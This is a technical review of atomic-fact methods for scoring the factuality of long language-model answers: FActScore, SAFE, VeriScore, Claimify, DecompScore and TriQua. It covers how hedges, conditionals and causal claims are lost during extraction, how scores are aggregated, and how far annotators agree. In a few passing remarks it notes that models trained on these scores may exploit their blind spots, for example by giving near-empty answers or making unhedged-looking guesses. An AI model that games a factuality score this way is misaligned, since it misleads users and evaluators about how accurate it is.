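# Scoring Hedged, Conditional and Interdependent Claims in Atomic-Fact Evaluation of Long Text

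## How atomic-fact evaluation works

Atomic-fact evaluation is a family of methods for measuring the accuracy of long texts. An evaluator splits the text into short statements, looks for evidence on each one, and reports the share that the evidence supports. Researchers apply it mostly to answers from large language models, which can run to several paragraphs and tend to mix true and false statements. A single verdict on such an answer is too coarse to be useful, and verdicts on whole sentences are not much better. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence and found that about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

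Some developers now report atomic-fact scores for their models, and others train on them. OpenAI has charted the hallucination rates of GPT-5 and other reasoning models on prompt sets from this line of work, with results between 0.6% and 5.7% when the models could browse the web. Three of the five training methods that Amatya, Setty and colleagues reproduced in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reward a model according to claims extracted from its long answers. If the evaluation mishandles some kind of sentence, a model trained this way may learn to avoid or exploit it.

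Take an invented answer to a question about some bridge:

> The bridge probably opened in 1931. If the river floods, the lower deck closes. Because the original cables had rusted, engineers replaced them in 1974.

The first sentence contains a hedge, a word that expresses uncertainty about the assertion. The second is a conditional of the form "if A, then B", where A is the antecedent and B the consequent. The third gives a cause. All three are ordinary sentences, but they are hard to evaluate with a method that researchers first developed on biographies.

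### FActScore and SAFE

Min and colleagues defined an atomic fact as a short sentence conveying one piece of information, and FActScore as the percentage of a text's atomic facts that a given knowledge source supports. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and used Wikipedia as the knowledge source. Freelance fact-checkers labeled every fact, at a cost of about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which used a search engine, 71.5%.

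They then built an automatic estimator to save that money. For each system, the best variant came within two points of the human score, but no variant did so for all three. The one that worked for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was off by almost ten points on PerplexityAI.

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they consist largely of specific, checkable statements. They warned that their method does not apply where facts are more nuanced or debatable.

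*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) extended the method to other subjects with LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia and adds steps to rewrite vague claims and discard irrelevant ones. The paper also introduced a score that accounts for how much a response covers.

SAFE changed much less in how sentences are split. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, point out that SAFE uses FActScore's extraction prompt with only a brief task description added in front, and that it was validated only on FActScore's biography data. So even when SAFE splits a sentence about, say, flood control, the worked examples in its prompt are about actors and astronauts.

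Pipelines from 2025 and 2026 still extract short claims, look for evidence and count the supported ones. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *EAVer* that most pipelines process each claim largely in isolation. The definition of a claim has barely changed. The decomposition prompt in *MaxIM* (November 2026) still specifies self-contained sentences that each express a single fact.

### The stages, one at a time

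The pipeline starts by **selecting** the sentences that contain something to check. FActScore and SAFE both extract everything in the response, but SAFE then filters the claims for relevance. VeriScore, a successor by Song and colleagues, extracts only claims that pass a verifiability test. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, the relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. All three sentences in the bridge answer would presumably be selected.

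Next comes **decomposition**, the splitting of sentences into claims. (A claim here is any statement that the pipeline checks as one unit.) FActScore's program sends each sentence to a language model with the request to "breakdown the following sentence into independent facts", after several worked examples. An extractor that follows this kind of instruction naively returns something like the following for the bridge:

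1. The bridge opened in 1931.
2. The river floods.
3. The lower deck closes.
4. The original cables had rusted.
5. Engineers replaced them in 1974.

"Probably", "if" and "because" are all missing from the extracted facts. A strong current model might well keep some of them, but the instructions do not always help. One of FActScore's worked examples starts with a sentence saying that the astronaut Michael Collins served as the *back-up* pilot for the Gemini 7 mission. The example's list of facts includes "He served as the Command Module Pilot for the Gemini 7 mission", which the sentence does not assert. More directly, the splitting prompt in *VeriGraph* (2026), a system for checking data-analysis agents, contains the rule "Remove purely rhetorical or hedging text" two lines below the rule "Keep the original meaning". No extractor can obey both rules for "The bridge probably opened in 1931",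 because removing "probably" changes the meaning.

Decomposition is also unstable. Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice with VeriScore and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them.

**Decontextualization** rewrites a claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. "Them" in claim 5 becomes "the original cables", and "the bridge" becomes the name of the bridge, taken from the question. FActScore could skip this step because it checked every claim against the Wikipedia article on the person concerned. SAFE needed it because it used a search engine, so each claim had to identify its own subject.

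The rewriting mainly clarifies references. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes SAFE's version as aimed at pronouns and definite references, so it would add the river's name to "The river floods" but not the missing "if" clause. Some recent designers have noticed this gap, and the pipeline in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) has a separate step that restores missing comparisons and conditions.

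The fourth stage is **retrieval**. FActScore's estimator fetches five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. VeriScore searches Google for the claim and keeps up to ten results, so a search for "The river floods" may not return anything about a deck.

The choice of source can greatly affect scores. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search, precision fell by about twenty points for methods that produce long answers. *FactAlign* (2024), one of the training methods they reproduced, reports very little effect from replacing Google with a Wikipedia retriever. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because *FactAlign* bases its statement on correlations between claim counts (0.93 for supported claims, 0.82 for unsupported ones), and a correlation can stay high while every score drops.

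In the **verification** step that follows, FActScore's estimator gives a language model the retrieved passages, the claim, and the question "True or False?". The guidelines for the human fact-checkers also told them to read each fact together with its original sentence. If the sentence was that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize while she was at the Sorbonne, then "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" counted as supported only if she was there when she won. The automatic verifier doesn't get the original sentence, so it cannot recover a condition or hedge that the extractor dropped.

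A verdict of "not supported" can also mean either that the evidence contradicts a claim or that it doesn't settle it. When Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against search results, the evidence supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and was inconclusive for the remaining 42%. Most pipelines give the last two groups the same label, so a true claim without findable evidence is treated like a false one. A few separate them. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), for example, uses a third label, "Not known", and leaves those claims out of the percentage.

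### From verdicts to a score

The last stage is **aggregation**. Let C be the set of claims extracted from a response, |C| their number, and S the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}$$

FActScore is the average of P over all prompts except those the model refuses to answer. Excluding responses can raise an average substantially. Amatya and colleagues give a response with no claims a precision of zero. For one model that had learned to answer in about a word, excluding the responses with no claims would have raised average precision on one benchmark from 0.101 to 0.781.

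Precision alone also favors saying little, since a model can score 100% with one safe sentence. Min and colleagues acknowledged this and left recall, the coverage of what a response ought to contain, for later work. The difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of what an answer about a bridge ought to contain. SAFE's solution was to fix a target number K of supported claims and to treat recall as complete once a response reaches it:

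$$R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right)$$

F1@K is then the harmonic mean of the two, or zero when S is zero:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

(The VeriScore paper prints S with an extra factor of 1/|C|, which would make precision divide by the number of claims twice. Its authors describe S as the number of supported claims, and Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, write it as a plain count, which must be the intended reading.)

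K has no natural value. *FactAlign* sets it to 100. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that the tested models produce in each domain, which was 32 for LongFact and 11 for a set of everyday chatbot conversations. Using the median makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues found that changing those models could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses.

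A little algebra shows what the formula encourages. As long as S is no larger than K, it simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{|C| + K}$$

Suppose a response is below the target and the model adds one more claim, which has probability p of being supported. The expected score rises if p is greater than S/(|C| + K), which is half the current F1@K. With an F1@K of 0.6, for example, any extra claim with more than a 30% chance of being supported raises the score on average. If the score were precision alone, p would have to be greater than P. If the extractor strips hedges, adding "probably" to the claim does not change either threshold.

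### What the bridge answer loses

Now suppose the facts are these. The bridge opened in 1932. Its operator does close the lower deck when the river floods, though there has been no flood in living memory. The cables had rusted, and engineers did replace them in 1974, but they did it to carry heavier traffic and would have done it anyway. A verifier might then produce these verdicts:

| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
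|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | It opened in 1932. | Not supported |
| The river floods. | No record of a flood. | Not supported |
| The lower deck closes. | The deck is open every day. | Not supported |
| The original cables had rusted. | An inspector found rust. | Supported |
| Engineers replaced the original cables in 1974. | They did. | Supported |

Precision is 2/5, or 0.4. With K set to 4, recall is 0.5 and F1@K is about 0.44. But the first sentence was a cautious guess that was off by a year, and the second was true. The only outright error was the "because" in the third sentence, which is not in the table.

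A score like this makes sense only if the text asserts every unit outright, a verifier can check each unit alone, and every unit counts equally.

The first assumption fails for both the hedge and the conditional. The writer said "probably" about 1931, but the extracted claim omits the word, so the verdict is the same as if the writer had been certain. That word was also the writer's only statement of confidence, which any measure of calibration (whether stated confidence matches how often claims are true) would need. In the conditional, the writer asserted neither half, but the extractor turned the halves into claims 2 and 3. A news report of a flood last spring would make claim 2 a success, though the writer deserves neither credit nor blame for a claim they didn't make. A verifier that found the operator's flood rule might accept or reject claim 3.

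Checking units separately lets a false causal claim pass when both halves of the sentence have support, because no unit states the connection between them. In a real example from Song and colleagues, a model wrote that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation would not show that the victory solidified the reputation. Prompts still define the unit by its independence. The one in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) describes an atomic fact as "One verifiable fact that can stand alone".

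FActScore's human annotators could partly account for dependent claims by marking a claim "Irrelevant" when it elaborated on an earlier claim that had turned out false. The estimator labels claims only as true or false, so it has no equivalent option.

Of the three, Min and colleagues list only equal weight among their own assumptions. (Their other two are that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself.) For someone about to drive across, the flood rule matters far more than the opening year. The score also gives the flood sentence more weight, but only because the extractor split it into two claims. An extractor that kept the conditional whole would have produced four claims, three of them supported, for a precision of 0.75 instead of 0.4. This sensitivity to how sentences are split is one reason researchers disagree about how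 large a claim should be.

How much damage this does in practice depends on the texts. It may be modest for biographies, at least when ranking models. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt FActScore with openly available models and rescored ten systems. GPT-4's score fell from 73.1 to 50.1, but the new scores correlated with the old ones at above 0.99 across the ten systems. However, all ten were writing biographies, and both versions split the text in much the same way, so the correlation is little evidence that the scores can reliably compare a model that hedges with one that does not.

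## Which sentences count as claims, and how far annotators agree

Unlike biographies, answers to everyday questions often contain advice, opinions, made-up examples and guesses, so the designer of a pipeline has to decide which sentences to score. If the selection step drops a hedged or hypothetical sentence, no later step can reward its caution or penalize its error.

### What the prompts keep and drop

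The extraction instructions of FActScore and SAFE make no exception for opinions or guesses. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better", "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". For their own extractor, VeriScore, they define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with the modifiers, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it in the real world. They concede that this working definition is not formal.

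VeriScore's prompt excludes stories, personal experiences, opinions, advice and hypotheticals, such as statements using "would be" or the subjunctive. In one worked example, a sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett's remark that "you can't get your youth back", then speculates that NBA history might have been different if he had played elsewhere. The example answer lists only one claim, that Garnett made the remark.

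This rule depends on the verb's form. It excludes "If the river flooded, the lower deck would close", but an extractor could reasonably keep "If the river floods, the lower deck closes", which describes the same arrangement without a "would" or a subjunctive. The instructions also don't mention "probably", "may" or "reportedly", so an extractor will probably keep a hedged sentence about a past event, like the one that dates the bridge to 1931.

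VeriScore distinguishes well between kinds of text. From GPT-4's responses, it extracted about two claims per sentence for biographies and 0.03 for short stories.

Claimify, the extractor Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) present in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, selects sentences in two stages. In the first stage, a language model reads a sentence with the question and up to five sentences on either side, and classifies it as containing a verifiable proposition or not. Claimify runs this classification three times and keeps the sentence if at least two runs are positive. If only part of the sentence is verifiable, the model rewrites the sentence to keep only that part.

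The prompt for this stage has no general rule about hedges, but its examples strongly favor excluding hedged sentences. It lists "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" as a sentence with nothing to verify. On real answers, the model dropped "This could revolutionize transplantation, wound healing, organ function and lifespan", giving the word "could" as a reason. It also removed "may not survive much longer without conservation efforts" from a sentence about threatened organisms. But it kept a statement that an explosion can spin a neutron star at up to 600 rotations per second, where "can" describes a physical capacity rather than a guess.

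Forecasts are kept if the sentence attributes them to someone. In one of the prompt's examples, some economists anticipate that a regulation will double production costs and others predict a gradual increase, and the sentence is left unchanged. So "The drug could halve deaths" would be removed, but "Some doctors expect the drug to halve deaths" would stay. Verification then means checking whether some doctors expect this, which is much easier than establishing the drug's effect. Claimify's later decomposition prompt requires the extractor to retain who said what.

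The second stage, disambiguation, looks for two problems. A sentence has referential ambiguity if it is unclear what a word or phrase such as "they" or "next year" refers to, and structural ambiguity if its grammar allows more than one reading. Claimify drops the entire sentence, including any clear parts, unless a group of readers given the question and the context would likely agree on how to interpret it. For example, it dropped a sentence that cited CNN on solar power and added that solar "could dominate the US electricity grid" within 10 years, because it was unclear which year to count from and whether the forecast was CNN's or the writer's.

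Hedges can create structural ambiguity too. In "The bridge probably opened in 1931 and carried trams", "probably" may apply only to the opening date or also to the trams. None of the six worked examples in Claimify's disambiguation prompt covers this kind of ambiguity, so its output is hard to predict.

Excluding guesses from the score is fair to a cautious writer, who never asserted them as fact. But it also lets a model write "This could cure diabetes within five years" without risking its score. SAFE would count that sentence and probably mark it unsupported.

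### Four extractors on the same answers

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, an extractor that splits sentences and rewrites the results in a single prompt. They ran all four with GPT-4o on BingCheck, a set of 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot on a wide range of topics. Three annotators labeled whether each of the 6,490 sentences in these answers contains a verifiable factual claim.

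In the table below, recall is the share of sentences with a factual claim from which the extractor took at least one claim. Specificity is the share of sentences without a factual claim from which the extractor took nothing. The third column gives the share of extracted claims that follow from the sentence and its context, as judged by a language model.

| Extractor | Claims | Claims that follow from the text | Sentence recall | Sentence specificity |
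|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 99.6% | 2.7% |

SAFE returned three times as many claims as VeriScore from the same answers. Most of this gap comes from sentence selection. SAFE took claims from 98.7% of the sentences and VeriScore from 40.4%, while the number of claims per selected sentence differed much less (3.8 against 2.9). DnD split sentences more finely than either, at 4.6 claims per sentence, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text.

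Annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the 5,900 sentences used for the coverage analysis. VeriScore therefore missed roughly 1,200 sentences that contained claims, and SAFE extracted claims from roughly 2,000 that contained none. These two errors affect a score differently.

Suppose an answer contains 20 checkable claims, of which the evidence supports 16, and let K be 16. Precision is 0.8 and F1@K is 0.89. An extractor that also takes ten pieces of advice and opinion, none of which a search can support, reports a precision of 16/30, or 0.53, and an F1@K of 0.70. The answer looks much less factual than it is. (Trivial extras can push the other way, since "3.2 is a number" is true.)

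An extractor that misses a random quarter of the 20 claims still gives a precision of about 0.8. Its F1@K falls to 0.77 because it finds only 12 supported claims. This loss mostly disappears if K is the median number of claims from the same extractor, as in VeriScore, because K then falls too.

The misses do more harm when they are not random. If the four unsupported claims are all guesses with "could", using an extractor that drops such guesses gives a precision of 1 and an F1@K of 1. A second model that made the same four guesses without "could" would stay at 0.89. Whether this difference is fair depends on how much credit a hedge should get, but here the selection step determines that credit before any evidence is checked.

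The BingCheck comparison favors Claimify partly because the annotation guidelines and Claimify's selection prompt share their idea of a factual claim and several example sentences, including the one about AI and healthcare. An extractor that keeps "could" sentences is wrong under those guidelines. SAFE was not instructed to skip anything, so its 6.5% largely follows from its design. Claimify's high scores partly reflect how similar its instructions were to the annotators'.

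The second is that Metropolitansky and Larson left out the sentences that Claimify could not disambiguate, so these don't count as misses. They excluded 590 sentences in total, but about 520 of those were fragments, references and the like. Even if Claimify's disambiguation stage had wrongly dropped 100 sentences, its recall would still be above 91%.

In a finer comparison, a language model broke each sentence into pieces of information and checked which of them the claims covered. VeriScore's recall drops to 56.1% on this measure and Claimify's to 87.6%, so VeriScore also loses material from sentences it does select. The study covers one dataset and one extraction model, and newer models may follow the same prompts differently.

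### Agreement on selection

Percentage agreement is easy to read but is inflated when one label dominates. Chance-corrected coefficients, such as Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, are 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Readers can interpret a coefficient only if they know what question the annotators answered, and the questions in this literature vary a lot.

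Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators marked whether each sentence contained at least one verifiable factual claim. Their guidelines class advice, opinion, interpretation and speculation as unverifiable. Agreement (alpha) was 0.44 in a first practice round on nine answers and 0.54 in a second, and the annotators discussed their disagreements after each round. It was 0.72 on the remaining 378 answers, where two people labeled every sentence independently. The practice figures are noisy because nine answers contain only about 150 sentences, but discussion seems to have removed much of the disagreement.

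Some disagreement remained. The annotators also marked how confident they were, and on the 82% of sentences where both were confident, alpha was 0.86. Metropolitansky and Larson give no separate figure for the other 18%. But if factual and non-factual sentences were equally common in both groups, the annotators must have disagreed on more than 40% of these uncertain sentences, which is close to the rate expected by chance. They seem to have known which sentences were hard, and the guidelines barely helped on those. One of the two researchers was also an annotator and decided the final label wherever two annotators disagreed, so the labels for the uncertain sentences largely reflect one person's judgment.

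Song and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77 for a different judgment. Three raters saw a text next to two lists of claims, one from VeriScore and one from SAFE, and picked the list that better covered the text's verifiable content. All three picked the same list for 99 of the 120 texts, and SAFE's list received 26 of the 360 votes.

This kappa depends on whether one counts votes by list position or by method. Counted by position ("list 1" or "list 2"), it is about 0.77, because the study randomized the order and each position got about half the votes. If one counts the same votes by method (VeriScore or SAFE), raters voting at random in the observed proportions would agree 87% of the time. The observed agreement is 88%, so kappa falls to about 0.13. The votes show that raters strongly preferred VeriScore's lists, but not that they could agree on which texts were exceptions.

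The comparison was also easy, because one list contained plenty of unverifiable material and the other contained little. After setting aside identical lists, two authors compared lists from GPT-4 with lists from a smaller model trained to imitate it. They agreed on 106 of the remaining 169 cases, with a kappa of 0.43. They attributed the modest agreement to the similar quality of the lists, which seems right. This suggests that people agree much more on whether a list is bad than on which of two decent lists is better.

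### Agreement on verdicts

Most agreement figures quoted for atomic-fact evaluation concern verification, where annotators judge a finished claim against evidence. For VeriScore, three annotators labeled the same 50 claims as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. All three agreed on 82% of the claims, and kappa was 0.73.

Annotators can agree quite reliably that a search has failed, so agreement here does not mean that anyone learned whether the claims were true. Conflicting search results were rare. For nearly all the inconclusive claims, 40% of the full sample, the search results left some part of the claim unsettled. Song and colleagues tried to resolve 15 of the inconclusive claims by reading the full web pages and searching further. They confirmed one and found weak evidence against another. Two were too vague to check, and the other 11 remained unresolved.

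Min and colleagues had two fact-checkers label the same facts for a tenth of their biographies. The fact-checkers agreed on 96% of the labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Correcting these raw percentages for chance agreement, using the overall shares of the three labels (supported, not supported and irrelevant), gives kappas of roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73.

Agreement is lower in medicine. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, two experts judged whether a systematic review supported, contradicted or did not support each extracted fact. They agreed on 69% (kappa 0.52). They agreed on 83% (kappa 0.66) for the simpler question of whether a model's answer covered a given fact from the review's conclusions. The automatic judge matched the experts about as well as they matched each other. This is a good result, but it means the experts' labels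 could hardly be used to identify a more accurate judge.

Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, which training and double-checking can reduce. Min and colleagues sorted their disagreements by cause and classed 21% as annotation mistakes. They attributed about 70% to facts on which informed people can differ. For example, Gerhard Fischer is widely known as the inventor of the metal detector, and the title of his Wikipedia article calls him an inventor, but he actually commercialized it. Other cases depended on how strictly to read the source, or on whether a fact that the page made very likely but never stated should count as supported. Better-trained annotators would find these cases just as hard, although a stricter convention could make their answers uniform.

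Claims with uncertain wording are among the debatable cases. Song and colleagues describe a claim that the traits parents "can" choose include eye color and intelligence. According to one search result, parents "could" in theory select embryos by eye color. Two annotators accepted the claim, and the third marked it inconclusive because the evidence showed only what might be possible. All three understood the task but disagreed on whether "could" supports "can", which the verification rules do not cover.

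### Agreement on the claims themselves

In all these verification studies, the annotators worked from a list of claims that someone else had prepared. InstructGPT drafted Min and colleagues' list, and one group of annotators revised it. They often drew the boundaries between facts differently from the model, splitting facts in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. The 88% to 96% agreement comes from a second group, who labeled the finished list, so it doesn't show whether two people would have produced the same list.

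This can matter more than disagreement over verdicts. If two fact-checkers scored the five-claim list for the bridge answer and two others scored the list that keeps the conditional whole, each pair might agree on every verdict and so have a kappa of 1. But the first pair would report a precision of 0.4 and the second 0.75.

*An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues, 2025) is a rare example of a paper that shows how much such a procedure can leave out. Three linguists annotated 100 sentences from the Israeli parliament. They agreed on the set of claims in 65 of them, and Goldin and colleagues computed agreement only on those. Of the 65, 56 contained a single claim, so there was little to disagree about.

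Even there, kappa was just 0.58 on whether a claim was worth checking, not worth checking, or not a factual proposition. All three annotators gave the same label in 37 sentences, which is 57% of the 65 but 37% of the original 100. They fully agreed on 35% of the 65 for the labels that record the speaker's stance, including how confident the speaker sounds. This last measure is strict because the annotators had to match on several labels at once and mark exactly the same words.

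Studies that measure agreement on the claims directly have found very different results. In *VISTA* (2025), which covers factuality in dialogue, annotators could add, edit or remove machine-generated claims. The average overlap between two annotators' sets was 0.75 by Jaccard similarity (shared claims divided by all distinct claims) and 0.86 by F1. Two annotators who each listed seven claims, six of them matching, would get these scores. *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.93 for picking out statements in health videos and 92% agreement on splitting them. Neither figure corrects for chance. Calculating kappa requires a count of the items that both annotators rejected, and the claims that nobody extracted have no natural count.

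A machine draft probably raises such agreement figures, because two people editing the same draft will agree on whatever they both leave unchanged. Agreement still takes time even with a draft. For *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), two annotators spent an average of 36 seconds per sentence refining facts drafted by Gemini 3 Pro, then another 48 seconds reaching a consensus.

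Annotators can also approve a list of facts more easily than they can independently produce the same list. Two doctors assessed the facts extracted for the health-synthesis benchmark. Across 200 sentences and 469 facts, they judged 96% of the facts faithful to the source and 98% of the sentences fully covered. Their agreement on these and similar qualities ranged from 0.60 to 0.96 on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that handles lopsided labels better than kappa. The doctors found the lists acceptable, but a sentence can have several acceptable lists, and these may lead to different scores.

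Conventions also differ between projects. *VISTA*'s annotators agreed well with one another, but their consensus differed from the original datasets' labels in 26.4% of turns. Most of these were turns that the earlier annotators had treated as verifiable and *VISTA*'s annotators judged unverifiable. High agreement within a team may largely reflect the team's shared rules, and a team with other rules would select different sentences.

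The most direct evidence on conditionals comes from Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*. They wrote guidelines for extracting facts from German administrative documents, with explicit instructions for conditionals and conjunctions, and revised them several times. They gave the same guidelines to seven language models, then matched facts across the extracted lists by similarity of meaning and measured the overlap. Agreement remained "highly variable" between people, between models, and between people and models.

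Annotators differed most in how finely they split conditional and conjunctive sentences, and in whether they repeated a condition in every fact that depended on it. The models often left conditions out. Only three documents had two human annotators, which is too few to estimate how common the problem is among people. But these disagreements persisted after the kind of revision and practice that helped Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators with a simpler question.

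Schmidt and colleagues attribute disagreement between annotators to the definition of an atomic fact, which requires each fact to be both independent and simple. These requirements conflict because a fact can stand alone only if it includes its conditions, which make it longer. Annotators who prioritize different requirements will keep producing different lists of facts, however carefully they work.

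## How large a claim should be and which qualifiers it should keep

Small claims make it easier to locate an error. If "Engineers replaced the original cables in 1974" is false, a checker who splits the sentence can tell whether the mistake concerns the engineers, the cables or the year. However, splitting can remove words that the resulting claims need. A large claim keeps those words, but one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail. Schmidt and colleagues' annotators disagreed over the same conflict between simple and independent facts, and extractor designers have resolved it in different ways.

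### Where to stop splitting

Some of the finest splits come from Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. They based their definition on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which an atomic fact is a property of an individual or a relation between individuals, and atomic facts make up all other facts. To handle verbs, they added neo-Davidsonian analysis, a tradition that builds on the philosopher Donald Davidson and treats an event as an individual with properties of its own. The sentence about the cables then becomes:

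$$\exists e\,[\text{replacing}(e) \wedge \text{agent}(e, \text{engineers}) \wedge \text{object}(e, \text{cables}) \wedge \text{time}(e, 1974)]$$

"Engineers replaced the cables in 1974" splits into the claims that a replacement took place, that engineers did it, that they did it to the cables, and that it happened in 1974. Splitting stops when every piece states one property or one relation between two things. Existence doesn't count as a property. "Sherlock Holmes was a detective who worked in London" has the same form as a sentence about a real detective, so a reader can't tell from the text alone whether Holmes existed.

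This analysis also helps to explain which qualifiers an extractor can safely cut. The parts of the formula are joined by "and", so the sentence implies each of them. If engineers replaced the cables in 1974, then they replaced the cables, so cutting "in 1974" leaves a weaker claim that the writer still made. The time and place of an event usually work like this, but "probably", "if", "almost" and "excluding" don't. A bridge that probably opened in 1931 may have opened in 1932, so cutting "probably" leaves a stronger claim than the writer made. Grammar alone is a poor guide to which qualifiers are safe to cut. One method that Wanner and colleagues tested splits sentences by their grammar, and it turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil".

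"A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition" introduced DecompScore to compare extractors. The score is the average number of claims per text that the original sentences support, as judged by a language model. The paper tested extractors on FActScore's biographies of 500 people, written by each of 12 models. Its own extractor, whose prompt contained examples split by hand, scored 42.3. FActScore's prompt scored about 32. The prompt from WiCE, a project on checking Wikipedia sentences against their sources, had the lowest score, 20.0. The measured factual precision of the same biographies also changed with the extractor.

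The examples in a prompt seemed to matter more than the definition or the instruction. Two prompts with different instructions but the same examples both scored about 32 and produced identical lists for a test sentence about the mathematician John Nash. Even with hand-split examples, the model did not fully apply the definition. For a sentence saying that Alfred Hitchcock died on a certain date in Bel-Air, none of the extractors produced the bare claim that he died.

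DecompScore assumes that more supported claims are better. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, objects that an extractor could earn a very high score by paraphrasing the same fact repeatedly. Huang proposes three measures instead. Completeness is the probability, according to a trained model, that the claims together support the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the text supports. The third measure, semantic entropy, penalizes overlap. A model puts two claims in the same cluster C if one supports the other, and with P(C) as the share of claims in a cluster, the score is

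$$-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C)$$

Five paraphrases of one fact score 0, and five distinct facts score log 5, or about 1.61. An extractor that returns the original sentence whole also scores 0, so this measure still rewards splitting. For the bridge answer, it gives a higher score to the five-claim list than to the list that keeps the conditional whole (1.61 against 1.39). Only a check for correctness can penalize the split, since the conditional doesn't imply that the river floods.

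It is unclear whether Huang's model would detect that a claim has lost an "if" condition. It reached 99% accuracy on the *DecMetrics* test data, but the negative examples for correctness there were claims taken from other parts of a text, which are much easier to recognize than claims with a missing condition.

Metropolitansky and Larson don't evaluate atomicity because splitting has no clear endpoint. An extractor can split their example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", into one claim per state, but could then go on to "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". The Russellian definition answers part of this objection, since it excludes existence and stops at single properties and relations. But a logical endpoint isn't necessarily useful for fact-checking. "California has implemented a ban" is about as simple as a relation gets, but checking it is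 of little use because California has surely banned something.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, also start from Russell's logical atomism, but they call a claim indivisible only if splitting it further would lose meaning. They also require a claim to be verifiable, make sense without its context, and contain enough information to be unambiguous. Under this definition, a conditional should count as one atomic claim, because neither half means the same on its own.

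Their annotators wrote 4,956 claims for 500 answers in Chinese, and the models of the time rarely reproduced them. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of 11% for exact matches and 36% when close paraphrases counted. A small model trained on 350 of the answers reached 41% and 66%, probably because it learned conventions that the annotators followed but the definition does not specify.

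VeriScore defines a claim as a single event or state with the modifiers that identify it, which falls between these extremes. "Engineers replaced the original cables in 1974" would stay whole. Anisha Gunjal and Greg Durrett's "molecular facts" (2024) are a similar compromise, but they start from small claims and add context. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) describes the method as trying to make a claim stand alone while adding as little as possible. A language model first lists what is ambiguous in the claim, then rewrites the claim accordingly in response to a second prompt.

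Gunjal and Durrett developed this method for biographies of people who share a name, where a few words such as "the actor from Northern Ireland" can be enough to identify the person. Metropolitansky and Larson criticize it for requiring the model to resolve every ambiguity and for relying on what the model learned in training instead of on the text. The added words can therefore introduce an error that was not in the original.

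### One wrong year

Liu and colleagues compare these approaches on the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, a 2024 extractor, turns it into triples of a subject, a relation and an object. VeriScore keeps the full sentence. Liu and colleagues' system, TriQua, extracts one base triple and attaches the qualifiers to it as separate items.

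Suppose that the population figure and the exclusion are right, but the figure is from an earlier year.

| Form | Extracted from the sentence | Score if only the year is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Triples (RefChecker) | France, has population of, 64.5 million; this population, recorded in, 2026; this population, excludes, overseas departments | 2/3 |
| Full sentence (VeriScore) | As of 2026, the population of France, excluding overseas departments, was 64.5 million | 0/1 |
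| Triple with qualifiers (TriQua) | France, has population of, 64.5 million; time: 2026; excluding: overseas departments | 2/3 |

RefChecker's triples and TriQua get the same score here, but RefChecker's score is less reliable because its verifier has to judge "France has population of 64.5 million" without the year or the exclusion. If the search returns a total that includes the overseas departments, the verifier may reject the claim, which would lower the score to 1/3. TriQua's verifier receives the triple and its qualifiers together and marks the parts that are wrong. Each base triple and each qualifier counts as one unit, and TriQuaScore is the share of distinct units that the evidence supports.

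Liu and colleagues consider VeriScore's score of zero unfair because part of the sentence is correct. Whether it is unfair depends on what the reader wanted. The sentence is still useful to someone who wanted a rough idea of France's size, but it gives the wrong figure to someone who needed the one for 2026.

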